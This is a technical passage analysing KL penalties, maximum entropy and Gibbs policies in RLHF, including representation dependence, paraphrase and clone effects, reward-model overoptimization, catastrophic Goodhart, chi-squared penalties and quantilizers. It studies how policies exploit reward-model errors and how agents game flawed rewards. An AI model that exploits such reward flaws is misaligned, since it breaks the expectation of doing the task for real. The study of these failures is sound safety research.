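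If the trained policy and the reference have the same spread σ, the divergence between them is the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ². For a difference of 0.5, this is 12.5 nats when σ is 0.1 and 1,250 nats when σ is 0.01. The gradient also grows without bound as σ shrinks, which makes training unstable and pushes the agent toward the imitator's predicted action in the states where that prediction is poor. Setting a minimum spread keeps the gradient bounded but does not make the reference less certain far from its data. Rudner and colleagues replaced the reference network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, and the agents learned better on simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

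The two remedies conflict. Rudner and colleagues want the reference to spread its probability in unfamiliar states so that the agent can learn something better, while Cohen and colleagues want it to withhold probability there because an agent can exploit any action the reference allows. A wide distribution accurately represents uncertainty about what an expert would do. But a KL penalty also uses that distribution to determine what the agent is permitted to do, and uncertainty about whether a trusted person would do something is a poor reason to permit it. Which remedy is better depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A simulated robot can explore safely, but an agent with access to a hospital's records should stop and ask.

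### Resetting the reference during training

A developer can also move away from a restrictive reference by replacing it with the latest trained policy and training again. If each round reaches its optimum with the same rewards and β, the exponents add, as noted earlier. The table shows this for the three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, starting probabilities of .7, .2 and .1, and β = 1.03.

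| Round | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | KL from the round's reference (nats) | KL from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .363 | .274 | .363 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | .100 | .200 | .700 | 0.27 | 1.17 |
| 3 | .018 | .096 | .886 | 0.11 | 1.80 |

A developer who monitors only the divergence within each round would see it fall while the policy keeps moving away from the original model.

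Resetting π_ref can help when it underrates a good option. In the planning example, the penalty limited the probability of a valid step to 13%, and a second round would raise that limit to 96%. But resetting amplifies errors in the reward just as much, and it doesn't change habits unrelated to the reward.

Replacing the reference with the latest policy after each round also undoes preference matching. If 70% of people prefer one of two responses and the first reference gives them equal probability, one round with β = 1 gives the preferred response a probability of 70%, and five rounds give it 98.6%. Collecting new comparisons before each round would not prevent this, because the new raters would again be split 70 to 30. In Bayesian terms, each round is an update on the same preference as if it were new evidence.

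A reward constraint does not have this problem. If the developer requires an expected reward of at least 1, the policy from the first round in the table meets the requirement exactly. That policy becomes the new reference and already satisfies the constraint, so further rounds leave it unchanged.

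## How the description of outcomes changes the policy

A reference policy assigns a probability to every response on a list, called the outcome space. Two answers that differ only by a comma are separate items on a list of token strings but a single item on a list of meanings. Maximizing entropy can give different policies for different lists.

Result 2 in Seidenfeld's 1986 paper gives an example. Suppose the mean roll of a die is 55/14, or about 3.93. The maximum entropy probabilities over the six faces then rise steadily from one to six. If the faces are subdivided into fourteen cells, so that the one stays whole, the two and four become two cells each, and the three, five and six become three cells each, the uniform distribution over the cells already has the required mean. It is therefore the new maximum entropy solution.

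| Outcomes on the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six faces | .111 | .129 | .150 | .174 | .202 | .234 |
| Fourteen cells | .071 | .143 | .214 | .143 | .214 | .214 |

With the longer list a three is more likely than a four, although the reasoner has learned nothing new about the die.

The mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a similar puzzle in 1889. If we draw a chord at random across a circle, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle? The answer is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints uniformly on the circumference, 1/2 if we choose the chord's distance from the centre uniformly along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint uniformly within the circle. Jaynes argued in 1973 for 1/2, because the problem does not fix the circle's exact size or position and only that answer stays the same when both change slightly. His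 answer suits long straws thrown from a distance, but not a chord drawn by picking two points on the circumference.

### What full independence would cost

Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, consider an object we know nothing about. If our vocabulary contains only the word "colorful", maximum entropy gives the object a probability of 1/2 of being colorful. Suppose we instead use the words "red", "blue" and "green", and call an object colorful if at least one of them applies. The object is then colorful in seven of the eight possible cases, so the probability rises to 7/8.

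The description of outcomes also affects the maximum entropy distribution when we have some information. If we know only that half of all birds fly, and we describe each animal by whether it is a bird and whether it flies, maximum entropy assigns probability 1/2 to the animal being a bird. If we instead use the terms "bird" and "flying bird", there are only three possibilities, since every flying bird is a bird, and the probability rises to 2/3.

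Any other rule would also depend on how outcomes are described if it gave "colorful" a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Halpern and Koller call a rule representation independent if it gives matching answers under every translation that preserves the logical relations between statements. Suppose that such a rule gives "colorful" a probability α strictly between 0 and 1, and that a colorful object is exactly one of red, blue or green. We can translate "colorful" as "red", so red must also have probability α, and the same goes for blue and green. The probability of "red, blue or green" is therefore 3α. But we can also translate "colorful" as "red, blue or green", so that probability must equal α, which is impossible because α is greater than 0.

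Their theorem generalizes this argument. If everything we know consists of plain facts, without probabilities, a representation-independent rule lets us conclude almost nothing beyond what logic implies. At most, it adds that the probability of an unsettled statement is neither 0 nor 1. When the information includes probabilities, there are exceptions, but they are contrived. One of them turns "at least 1/4" into "at least 1/3" and otherwise adds nothing. A stronger requirement excludes such rules. When new information relates two vocabularies without restricting what we can say in the first, conclusions stated in the first must not change. Every rule that meets this requirement adds little to what logic implies.

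According to a second theorem, no representation-independent rule can treat two unrelated quantities as independent by default. Shore and Johnson's system independence axiom for maximum entropy implies that default, so anyone who accepts their axioms must give up full representation independence.

Some defenders of maximum entropy see no loss in its dependence on how outcomes are described. Jaeger's *Measure Selection* (2013) compares asking whether there is life on Mars with asking whether there is plant life or animal life. If the only information is that the probability of life is at most .9, maximum entropy gives .5 for the first wording and .75 for the second. Jaeger reports that Paris and Vencovská replied that the choice of wording is relevant information. Halpern and Koller have some sympathy for this reply, but they consider two agents who have different sensors, and so different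 vocabularies, and have not yet observed anything. It would be strange if the agents disagreed about the distance to a tree, and stranger if they swapped opinions when they swapped sensors.

Halpern and Koller propose requiring invariance only under reasonable translations. For example, we may want to refine "colorful" into three colours, but we don't need a rule whose answers stay the same when "red" is translated as "sparrow". They prove that updating by minimum KL divergence is invariant under a translation exactly when the priors for the two vocabularies already agree. Maximum entropy starts from a uniform prior, so its answer doesn't change when every outcome splits into the same number of parts. The faces in Seidenfeld's example split unevenly, but the fourteen cells would give the same answer as the six faces if each face's cells shared that face's original prior weight of 1/6.

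### Ten paraphrases and one different answer

A language model's outcomes are strings, and some meanings have far more wordings than others. Under an entropy bonus, a meaning with n wordings, each of reward R, gets a total probability proportional to n exp(R/β). Having ten times as many wordings therefore has the same effect as 2.3β of extra reward. In an example from Pitis, a model chooses among eleven responses of equal reward, ten of which paraphrase one another. The ten paraphrases together get 91% of the probability, and the one distinct answer gets 9%.

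Economists call this the red bus and blue bus problem, and Pitis traces it to Gérard Debreu in 1960. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. If the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) keeps the odds between car and red bus at 1:1, so each of the three options gets one third. But a second bus colour gives the commuter no reason to drive less, so a sensible prediction leaves the car at one half and divides the other half between the buses.

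Bad answers can also gain probability by having more wordings. In the example with three responses, rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a uniform reference, the worst response has a probability of .09 at β = 1.03. If it has ten wordings and the others have one each, its total probability rises to .51. A reward constraint limits the damage but does not remove it. If the developer requires an average reward of 1, the three meanings have a probability of one third each when each has one wording. Ten wordings for the worst meaning change the probabilities to .43, .14 and .43. The average reward is still 1, but the worst and best answers are both more common.

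### Splitting a wording under a KL penalty

A KL penalty is immune to this kind of relisting if the reward depends only on meaning. Write π(m) for the total probability of all the wordings of meaning m, and suppose that each of them has the same reward R(m). Adding up their Gibbs probabilities gives

π(m) = Σ π_ref(y) exp(R(m)/β) / Z = π_ref(m) exp(R(m)/β) / Z,

where the sum runs over the wordings y of m. Z is likewise the sum of π_ref(m) exp(R(m)/β) over all meanings. The individual wordings have disappeared from the formula. If we replace one wording with several that share its probability under π_ref, then π_ref(m) does not change, and neither does π(m).

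In the running example, suppose we split the best response, which has a reference probability of .1, into two wordings with reference probabilities of .06 and .04. The Gibbs policy gives them probabilities of .218 and .145, which add up to the .363 it gave the undivided response.

The penalty itself divides in the same way. For any policy,

KL(π‖π_ref) = KL over meanings + Σ π(m) KL(π(·|m)‖π_ref(·|m)).

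The second term is the average penalty for changing how the model words each meaning. These changes do not increase the reward here, so the best policy makes none and the term is zero. Training on strings therefore has the same target as training on meanings. The expected reward and the total divergence are also the same in both descriptions, so the result holds whether the developer fixes β, the average reward or a KL budget. Halpern and Koller's theorem covers the constrained version for any kind of constraint, provided the two reference distributions agree on the coarser outcomes.

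This is an advantage over plain entropy, but it protects only against changes in the list of outcomes. If π_ref gives each of the eleven responses in Pitis's example the same probability, the split is still 91% to 9% under a KL penalty, at every temperature. The number of paraphrases no longer matters by itself, but how often π_ref produces them does. Suppose a team tries to make its training data more varied by adding nine paraphrases of one of two equally common answers, each as often as the original. A model that imitates the new data will give that answer 91% of the time. The team has increased the total probability of that meaning instead of dividing its existing probability among the paraphrases, and fine-tuning with a KL penalty will preserve the change. The invariance proof does not settle whether π_ref's probabilities should have this influence.

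### Wordings with unequal scores

Reward models score strings, and two paraphrases seldom get exactly the same score. Without the assumption of equal scores, the total for a meaning becomes

π(m) = π_ref(m) E_ref[exp(r/β) | m] / Z,

where the average is over π_ref's wordings of m. The meaning therefore competes as if its reward were

β log E_ref[exp(r/β) | m].

By Jensen's inequality, this effective reward is at least the meaning's average reward, and it is higher whenever the wordings' scores differ. It approaches the average as β grows and the best wording's score as β shrinks toward zero. When the scores differ only slightly, the excess is about their variance divided by 2β.

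Suppose π_ref expresses two meanings, A and B, equally often. Every wording of A scores 1. Half of B's wordings score 0 and the other half score 2, so B's average score is also 1.

| β | Effective reward of A | Effective reward of B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.10 | .505 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.43 | .607 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.66 | .790 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.86 | .987 |

The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier choice between a safe action and a gamble, but the conclusion differs because the model chooses its wording rather than leaving it to luck. With β = 1, the model picks a high-scoring wording 88% of the time when it expresses B. If those wordings are actually better, for example because they are clearer, it makes sense to prefer B.

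If the score differences between B's wordings are noise in the reward model, the policy's preference for B is unjustified. All of B's wordings might be worth 1 to a user, but the reward model might add a point for some turn of phrase and subtract a point when it is missing. At β = 0.2, the policy would give B 99% of the time although the two answers are equally good. Meanings that allow many different styles seem more exposed to this problem than meanings with one standard wording, because the reward model's scores can vary more across their wordings. Averaging the scores of several paraphrases would reduce the problem but would require more scoring.

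### Tokens and length

We can also divide a model's output at different points along its length. The log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens:

log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] = Σ log [π(y_t|y_<t)/π_ref(y_t|y_<t)],

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything before it. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the left side is the divergence for whole sequences and the right side is the sum of the divergences at each token. The division into tokens therefore does not affect the penalty. A long word can be one token or four, provided that both models give the complete text the same probability as before.

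The target does change if we apply the Gibbs formula to each token separately. Suppose π_ref opens an answer with A or B equally often, and goes on to a correct answer 1% of the time after A and 99% of the time after B. As β approaches zero, the target for whole sequences becomes π_ref conditioned on success, which opens with B 99% of the time. A token-by-token rule with a reward only at the last step leaves the opening at 50:50 and then forces a correct ending. Both policies are always correct, but the first is 0.69 nats from π_ref and the second is 2.31 nats away, because it still opens with A half the time, and π_ref rarely reaches a correct answer from there. To get the whole-sequence target one token at a time, each token's exponent must include the value of what may follow, as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

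Developers may still find a token-level target useful. *GIFT* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Ordinary imitation pushes the probability of the solution's next token towards 1. GIFT instead multiplies the base model's odds of that token by a fixed factor and leaves the relative odds of the other tokens unchanged. Zhao and colleagues describe this target as a surrogate inspired by the sequence-level optimum. After the same reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 59.6% on six mathematics and programming benchmarks with GIFT, against 55.1% with ordinary imitation. This result supports using the token-level target whether or not it is the Gibbs policy for whole responses.

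Dividing the penalty by the length of the response is a more consequential change. Suppose that a developer maximizes the average of r(y) − (β/L) log [π(y)/π_ref(y)], where L is the number of tokens in y. Setting the derivative to zero gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(L (r(y) − c)/β − 1),

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. The temperature is now in effect β/L, so it falls as responses get longer. Take two responses with the same reward and the same probability under π_ref, one of 50 tokens and one of 100. The ordinary Gibbs policy leaves them at one half each. The length-normalized optimum gives the longer response 65%, at every β, because a departure from π_ref costs half as much per nat there.

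The normalized penalty also makes the policy depend on token counts. If a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, needs twice as many tokens for one language as for another, the penalty favours answers in the language that needs more tokens, even when the rewards are equal.

Length has an even larger effect on a plain entropy bonus, which favours the longest strings because there are so many more of them. Dividing the bonus by length, as Çağatan and Akgün did, reverses this bias. If all rewards are equal, the exact optimum then has an average length of about 3.7 tokens for any vocabulary size, provided the length limit is well above that. A developer who wants a particular distribution of lengths would do better to specify it in the reward or the reference.

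### Duplicated actions

In control tasks, the interface designer often decides how many actions there are. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms. The first has one button, which earns a reward of 1, and the second has ten buttons that all do the same thing as that one. Under an entropy bonus with β = 1, the second room has a value of 1 + log 10, or 3.30, and the agent goes there 91% of the time. A KL penalty towards a reference that is uniform over the two rooms and over the buttons within each room gives both rooms a value of 1, so the agent visits them equally often.

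Duplicates are hard to avoid when movements are continuous. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) considers a person who can walk around an obstacle on the left or on the right, both equally good. A Gibbs model with a uniform reference predicts that the person takes each path half the time. If we add two slight variants of the path on the right, the predicted chance of going left drops from .5 to .25.

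Bobu and colleagues tested this prediction online with 77 people, who had to pick a route across a small grid. With one route on each side, 47.5% chose the left. A separate group saw three similar routes on the right, and 41% of them chose the left. Based on the first group's choices, the Gibbs model predicted 23% for the second group, and Bobu and colleagues' alternative predicted 47.5%. The data were clearly inconsistent with 23% and consistent with 47.5%. With only 37 people in the second group, the experiment can't exclude a smaller effect of the extra routes, but it is good evidence that people don't count similar paths as separate options the way the Gibbs model does.

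Their model, LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′),

where the sum runs over all the available trajectories ξ′ and s measures the similarity of two trajectories. Three nearly identical paths on the right each get about a third of the weight, so the left keeps its share. LESS is still a Gibbs distribution. It replaces the uniform reference with one that gives less weight to crowded regions.

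Someone has to choose the features used to compare trajectories and how close two trajectories must be to count as similar. If the range of similarity is very narrow, only exact duplicates share their weight. If it is so wide that all trajectories count as similar, they all get the same discount and the reference is uniform again. Bobu and colleagues choose the range that best fits the density of a sample of trajectories, which is statistically reasonable but depends on which trajectories are in the sample.

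### Near-duplicates in preference data

The invariance proof takes the reward as given, but a learned reward can depend on which responses the raters saw. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2023) illustrates why with three guesses at someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of all people prefer dogs, "dog" should win half the time, however many words for a cat are on offer. A standard reward model that gives the three words equal rewards predicts that "dog" will win only a third of the time.

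The error can reverse a ranking. In their experiment, the prompt was a question about whether Oppenheimer had won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 usually gave concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones, and in the simulated data most annotators preferred the informative answers. The reward model learned the right order when annotators chose between one response from each model, but it scored the concise answers higher when they chose among one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

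Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer informative answers and choose at random among three similar ones, while the other 40% choose the only concise answer. Each informative answer then wins 20% of the time and the concise one 40%, so the fitted reward of the concise answer is higher by log 2. The concise answer gets the higher reward whenever the majority preferring informative answers is smaller than 75%. Xu and colleagues say that the flaw is not pronounced with the usual comparisons of two responses, but that two other training algorithms they study fail even on those.

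Adding similar responses to a dataset of pairwise comparisons can still affect the learned ranking when raters disagree with one another. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies what happens when such a dataset gains an approximate clone, a response very similar to one already in it. The paper builds on an earlier result that the standard method ranks responses by their average win rate against all the others in the dataset. Extra copies of a response therefore give more weight to comparisons with it.

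Suppose raters compare three descriptions of Paris, which stress romance, art and food. Of the raters, 35% prefer romance, then art, then food; 25% prefer romance, then food, then art; and 40% prefer art, then food, then romance. Romance beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. Art beats romance 40% of the time and food 75% of the time, so its average is 57.5%. If we add a second description that stresses food, romance still averages 60%, but art rises to 63.3% and takes first place, even though no rater has changed their opinion of romance or art.

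Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard method is not robust to such clones and propose one that is. Their method weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Adding a clone splits roughly the original's weight between the two. In one example, three responses have weights of .375, .25 and .375. Adding a clone of the third changes these weights to .34, .24 and .025, and the clone gets .395.

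Procaccia and colleagues also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, which also simulated the annotators. Under the standard method, romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art did after they added clones. The weighted method gave nearly the same rewards with and without the clones. They present this as an illustration and draw no conclusion about how common clones are in practice. Their theorem also assumes many comparisons for every pair, whereas real datasets often use each response only once.

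*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a related reversal in a simulation. With two options, the policy from standard RLHF almost always gave the one that most people preferred. Adding a third option made the policy switch almost entirely to the other original option. The paper proposes using a maximal lottery instead, which is a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats in an average head-to-head vote. The maximal lottery stayed with the majority's favourite in both cases.

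Gibbs policies satisfy IIA when the rewards are fixed. These reversals do not contradict that theorem, because here the added responses change the rewards.

### Separate temperatures for meaning and wording

The nested logit model, which Daniel McFadden introduced in the 1970s, relaxes IIA for similar options. It groups them into nests, such as "car" and "bus", and uses one temperature within a nest and another between nests. Pitis suggests putting responses with similar meanings in the same nest. With temperature β_w for wordings and β for meanings, a nest has value V = β_w log Σ exp(r/β_w) and probability proportional to exp(V/β).

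For ten paraphrases and one distinct answer of equal reward, the odds in favor of the paraphrases become 10^(β_w/β) to 1. If the two temperatures are equal, the paraphrases get 91% as before. If β_w is half of β, they get 76%, and their share approaches 50% as β_w approaches zero. As far as Pitis knows, nobody has yet developed RLHF on this basis.

A developer can make a similar change to the KL penalty by weighting its two terms separately, with β for each nat of change in the distribution over meanings and β_w for each nat of change in the wording of a given meaning. The effective reward of a meaning is then β_w log E_ref[exp(r/β_w) | m], which is close to the average reward of its wordings under the reference model when β_w is large. In the example with scores of 0 and 2, keeping β at 1 and raising β_w to 5 lowers the probability of B from 61% to 52%. It also lowers the probability that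 the model uses the high-scoring wording when it chooses B, from 88% to 60%. That is a loss if the high-scoring wordings are better, so the right β_w depends on how much the developer trusts the reward model's scores for style.

All these methods require a way to decide which responses are alike. Procaccia and colleagues measure the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes from a text, and assume that nearby responses are worth nearly the same to every rater. That assumption is plausible for descriptions of Paris, but "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" may also have nearby embeddings. If a penalty treated them as two wordings of one answer, π_ref would determine which dose the policy recommends.

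## Errors in the reward

The maximum entropy principle adds no information to what it is given, so it can't correct errors there. If a die was reported to average 4.5 because of a miscount, and its true average was 3.5, the principle would still give a six a probability of .347 instead of .167. In fine-tuning, the reward model supplies the information, so its errors carry over to the Gibbs policy.

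Suppose the measured reward is r(y) = v(y) + Δ(y), the true value plus an error. Then exp(r/β) = exp(v/β) exp(Δ/β), so overrating a response by one point raises its probability as much as a real one-point improvement would. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, shows that if two samples are equally likely under π_ref and the worse one has the higher reward, the optimal policy gives the worse one more probability.

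The example with three responses shows how the damage from an error in the reward depends on β. The reference probabilities are .7, .2 and .1, and the measured rewards are 0, 1 and 2. If the top-rated response is really worth 0, only the middle response has any value, so the true expected reward equals the middle response's probability.

| β | Measured reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (reference) | 0.40 | .200 |
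| 2 | 0.67 | .253 |
| 1.03 | 1.00 | .274 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | .193 |
| 0.2 | 1.99 | .013 |

In general, as 1/β grows, the expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of v and r under the current policy. This expected reward rises only while better responses from that policy tend to score higher. A reward model can meet this condition on π_ref's responses but not on the trained policy's.

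### Overoptimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found the same rise and fall in language models of the GPT-3 generation. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold reward.

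Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model and a and b are fitted constants. Under best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, it followed d(a − bd). This second formula was fitted to data up to n = 1,000 and correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward.

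In the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty helped the gold reward only by stopping the policy earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence. At a given divergence, policies trained with the penalty had a higher proxy reward but no measurably higher gold reward. One would expect this from a method that maximizes the proxy reward for a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that the result might be sensitive to the training settings.

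Random noise in the reward would not explain the decline by itself. If v and Δ are independent under π_ref, they stay independent under the Gibbs policy, like the successes in the earlier example with two tasks, and v has the same distribution as if the reward had been accurate. The only drawback is that part of the divergence comes from changing Δ, which doesn't raise the true reward. If v and Δ are normal with the same standard deviation s, a budget of K nats raises the true reward by s√K instead of s√(2K), but more optimization never lowers the true reward. Gao and colleagues concluded from a similar calculation that either the noise had some other distribution or something besides noise was involved.

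### Rare responses with enormous scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined what happens when errors have a different distribution. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Suppose ordinary responses all score about 0, but a flaw in the reward model gives a score of 10,000 to one worthless response, which π_ref produces once in 100 million attempts. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like π_ref has a measured reward of 100. Its divergence from π_ref is

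.01 log(.01/10⁻⁸) + .99 log .99 ≈ 0.13 nats.

The other 99% of responses are the same as before, so the true reward has hardly moved.

This policy is also the exact maximum entropy solution for a developer who requires an average reward of 100, and its β is about 723. The penalty form with β = 1 does far worse, because its Gibbs policy gives the flawed response practically every time. Raising β to 723 would reduce that response's probability to 1%, but a one-point reward difference between two ordinary responses would then change their odds by only 0.14%.

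Kwa and colleagues prove a general version. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential. If the measured reward is heavy-tailed under π_ref, some policies have an arbitrarily high average measured reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from π_ref. The proof uses a policy that assigns a total probability of c/t to responses scoring above t, which makes the average at least about c. The table lists the divergence for c = 100 with two different tails.

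| Score threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL if P(r > t) = t⁻³ | KL if P(r > t) = exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.75 nats | 99.7 nats |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.22 nats | 99.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.003 nats | 100 nats |

With the exponential tail, extreme scores are so rare that shifting probability toward them doesn't reduce the divergence needed to raise the average score. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence can't change the average true reward much, so all the gain in the heavy-tailed case comes from error. Kwa and colleagues call this failure catastrophic Goodhart.

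Strictly speaking, there is then no Gibbs policy, because the normalizing constant Z is infinite. For any required reward above π_ref's average, any policy that meets it can be replaced by another that also meets it with less divergence. Real models have finitely many responses of limited length, so the policy does exist, but the example with the flawed response shows what it can look like. Kwa and colleagues add that these low-divergence policies are not the only ones that score well, so training may not find them, and that a bounded reward rules them out. Bounding the reward is risky where real outcomes are heavy-tailed, since a trading agent with clipped rewards is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a loss at the clipping limit.

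For light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value, they prove that the true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that it has no upper bound. Independence is essential here. Suppose true values are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model is exact except for middling responses, those worth between −1 and 1, whose scores have normal errors with variance 4. The errors average zero at every true value. Yet a very high score is much more likely to come from a lucky middling response than from an excellent one. If the developer keeps only responses above a threshold and raises it indefinitely, the average true value approaches 1 and goes no higher. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among middling responses the selection still favours the best.)

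They also looked at the tails of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's rewards were roughly normal for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but harder to classify for random strings of tokens. A search for high-scoring strings found nothing dangerous. Giving the best string 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.026, with a divergence of 13.35 nats. With the same divergence, a developer could restrict the model to its best response in 630,000.

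So heavy tails probably don't cause overoptimization in models like these, although a stronger search might still find extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues think the likelier cause is that errors depend on quality, as when the features that raise a score also make a response worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### A penalty on the ratio

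The KL penalty is weak against rare errors because it depends on the logarithm of π/π_ref. In the example, a millionfold increase in one response's probability adds 13.8 nats to the penalty each time the policy gives that response, which is seldom. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) propose using the chi-squared divergence to penalize the ratio itself.

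Their reason is coverage. Raters compare responses from π_ref, so the comparisons limit the reward model's average squared error ε² on those responses, but the policy's responses are the ones that matter. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under the policy is at most ε√C, where

C = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y).

This coverage coefficient equals 1 plus the policy's chi-squared divergence from π_ref, so it is 1 for π_ref itself. If the developer subtracts βC from the measured reward, errors can add at most ε²/(4β) to the total for any policy, because that is the maximum of ε√C − βC. Collecting more comparisons reduces ε², which lowers the bound. A KL penalty gives no such bound, because a policy can have a small KL divergence from π_ref and a very large C.

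For example, a policy that gives the flawed response 1% of the time has a C of about 10,000. With β = 1, the chi-squared optimum gives it only 0.005% of the time, which adds 0.5 to the measured reward and incurs a penalty of 0.25. Since ε² is 1 here, the net gain of 0.25 is exactly the maximum under the bound.

Huang and colleagues turn this into a training method, χPO, by changing one line of DPO. The pure chi-squared optimum can give some responses zero probability, which DPO's derivation does not allow, so they combine the chi-squared penalty with the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the combined penalty limits the increase in any response's probability to a factor of roughly 11, compared with about 22,000 under the KL penalty alone.

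One of their examples, with numbers added, shows what can happen when the comparison data leaves out some responses. Half of π_ref's responses are decent and worth 0.5. Two rare responses have probability 0.005 each, one worth 1 and the other 0, and everything else is worth 0. The comparisons happen to include neither rare response, and the reward model swaps their values. With β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy gives the rare worthless response 60% of the time and has a true reward of 0.20, below π_ref's 0.255. The combined penalty limits that response to 3% and raises the true reward to 0.47.

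Part of this difference arises because the combined penalty is stronger at the same β. With the best β for this case, the policy under the KL penalty alone earns 0.42. Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate case in which the KL penalty alone fails at every value of β. They also prove that, given enough comparisons, χPO does nearly as well as any policy that π_ref covers well. The theorem assumes that ratings follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward, so it addresses errors from too little data, not errors from raters who reliably prefer the wrong thing.

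The experimental evidence is thinner. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the TL;DR summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO tolerated bad settings much better, but at the best setting for each method the difference was within the margin of error. Çağatan and Akgün, who used the same dataset and family of models, report in passing that they were unable to reproduce the results. They give no details, and they also failed to reproduce published DPO baselines on another dataset, so the trouble may lie in the training setups. For now, the coverage argument is stronger than the evidence that χPO gives better models.

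### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting the ratio directly with a quantilizer, which ranks the possible actions by measured reward and picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer whose reference is a distribution of human actions as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

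The quantilizer raises no action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. So if actions have a hidden, non-negative cost that averages k under π_ref, that cost averages at most k/q under the quantilizer. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, restates Taylor's theorem that no other strategy offers a better guarantee against such costs. The online post *when to use quantilization* gives the intuition that an adversary would put the whole cost on the action the strategy favoured most relative to the reference.

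This guarantee requires a much weaker assumption about the error than the one from the adversarial reading of the KL penalty, which depends on the average of exp(Δ/β). The flawed response makes the average error under π_ref only 0.0001, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 overstates its reward by at most 0.01. With β = 1, the same flaw lowers the KL guarantee by almost 10,000.

The table compares the three approaches on the earlier example, each with a measured reward of 1. The last column shows the results if the top-rated response is really worth 0, as assumed before.

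| Policy | Probabilities | Largest increase | KL (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs | .363, .274, .363 | 3.6 times | 0.32 | .27 |
| Chi-squared | .318, .364, .318 | 3.2 times | 0.33 | .36 |
| Quantilizer, q = .4 | .25, .50, .25 | 2.5 times | 0.43 | .50 |

The quantilizer does best here because the overrated response is the one π_ref gives least often. If the middle response were worthless instead, the order would reverse, with true rewards of .73, .64 and .50.

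Carey also shows that if the measured reward can underrate actions without limit as well as overrate them, only pure imitation has a guarantee, because a quantilizer may discard actions whose hidden benefits made up for hidden costs elsewhere. In three simulated control tasks, agents that maximized a flawed reward exploited it and did badly on the true one. Quantilizers did better than those agents in all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation only at making a one-legged robot hop, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

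MIRI adds that quantilizers depend heavily on the reference and do badly in repeated games. An agent that picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely as it is under the reference. To limit that increase to a factor of ten, the agent would have to rank whole sequences, which for language models means drawing and scoring many complete responses.

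### How much optimization the data support

Newer measurements link the safe amount of divergence to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold reward was roughly proportional to

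√min(log M, K),

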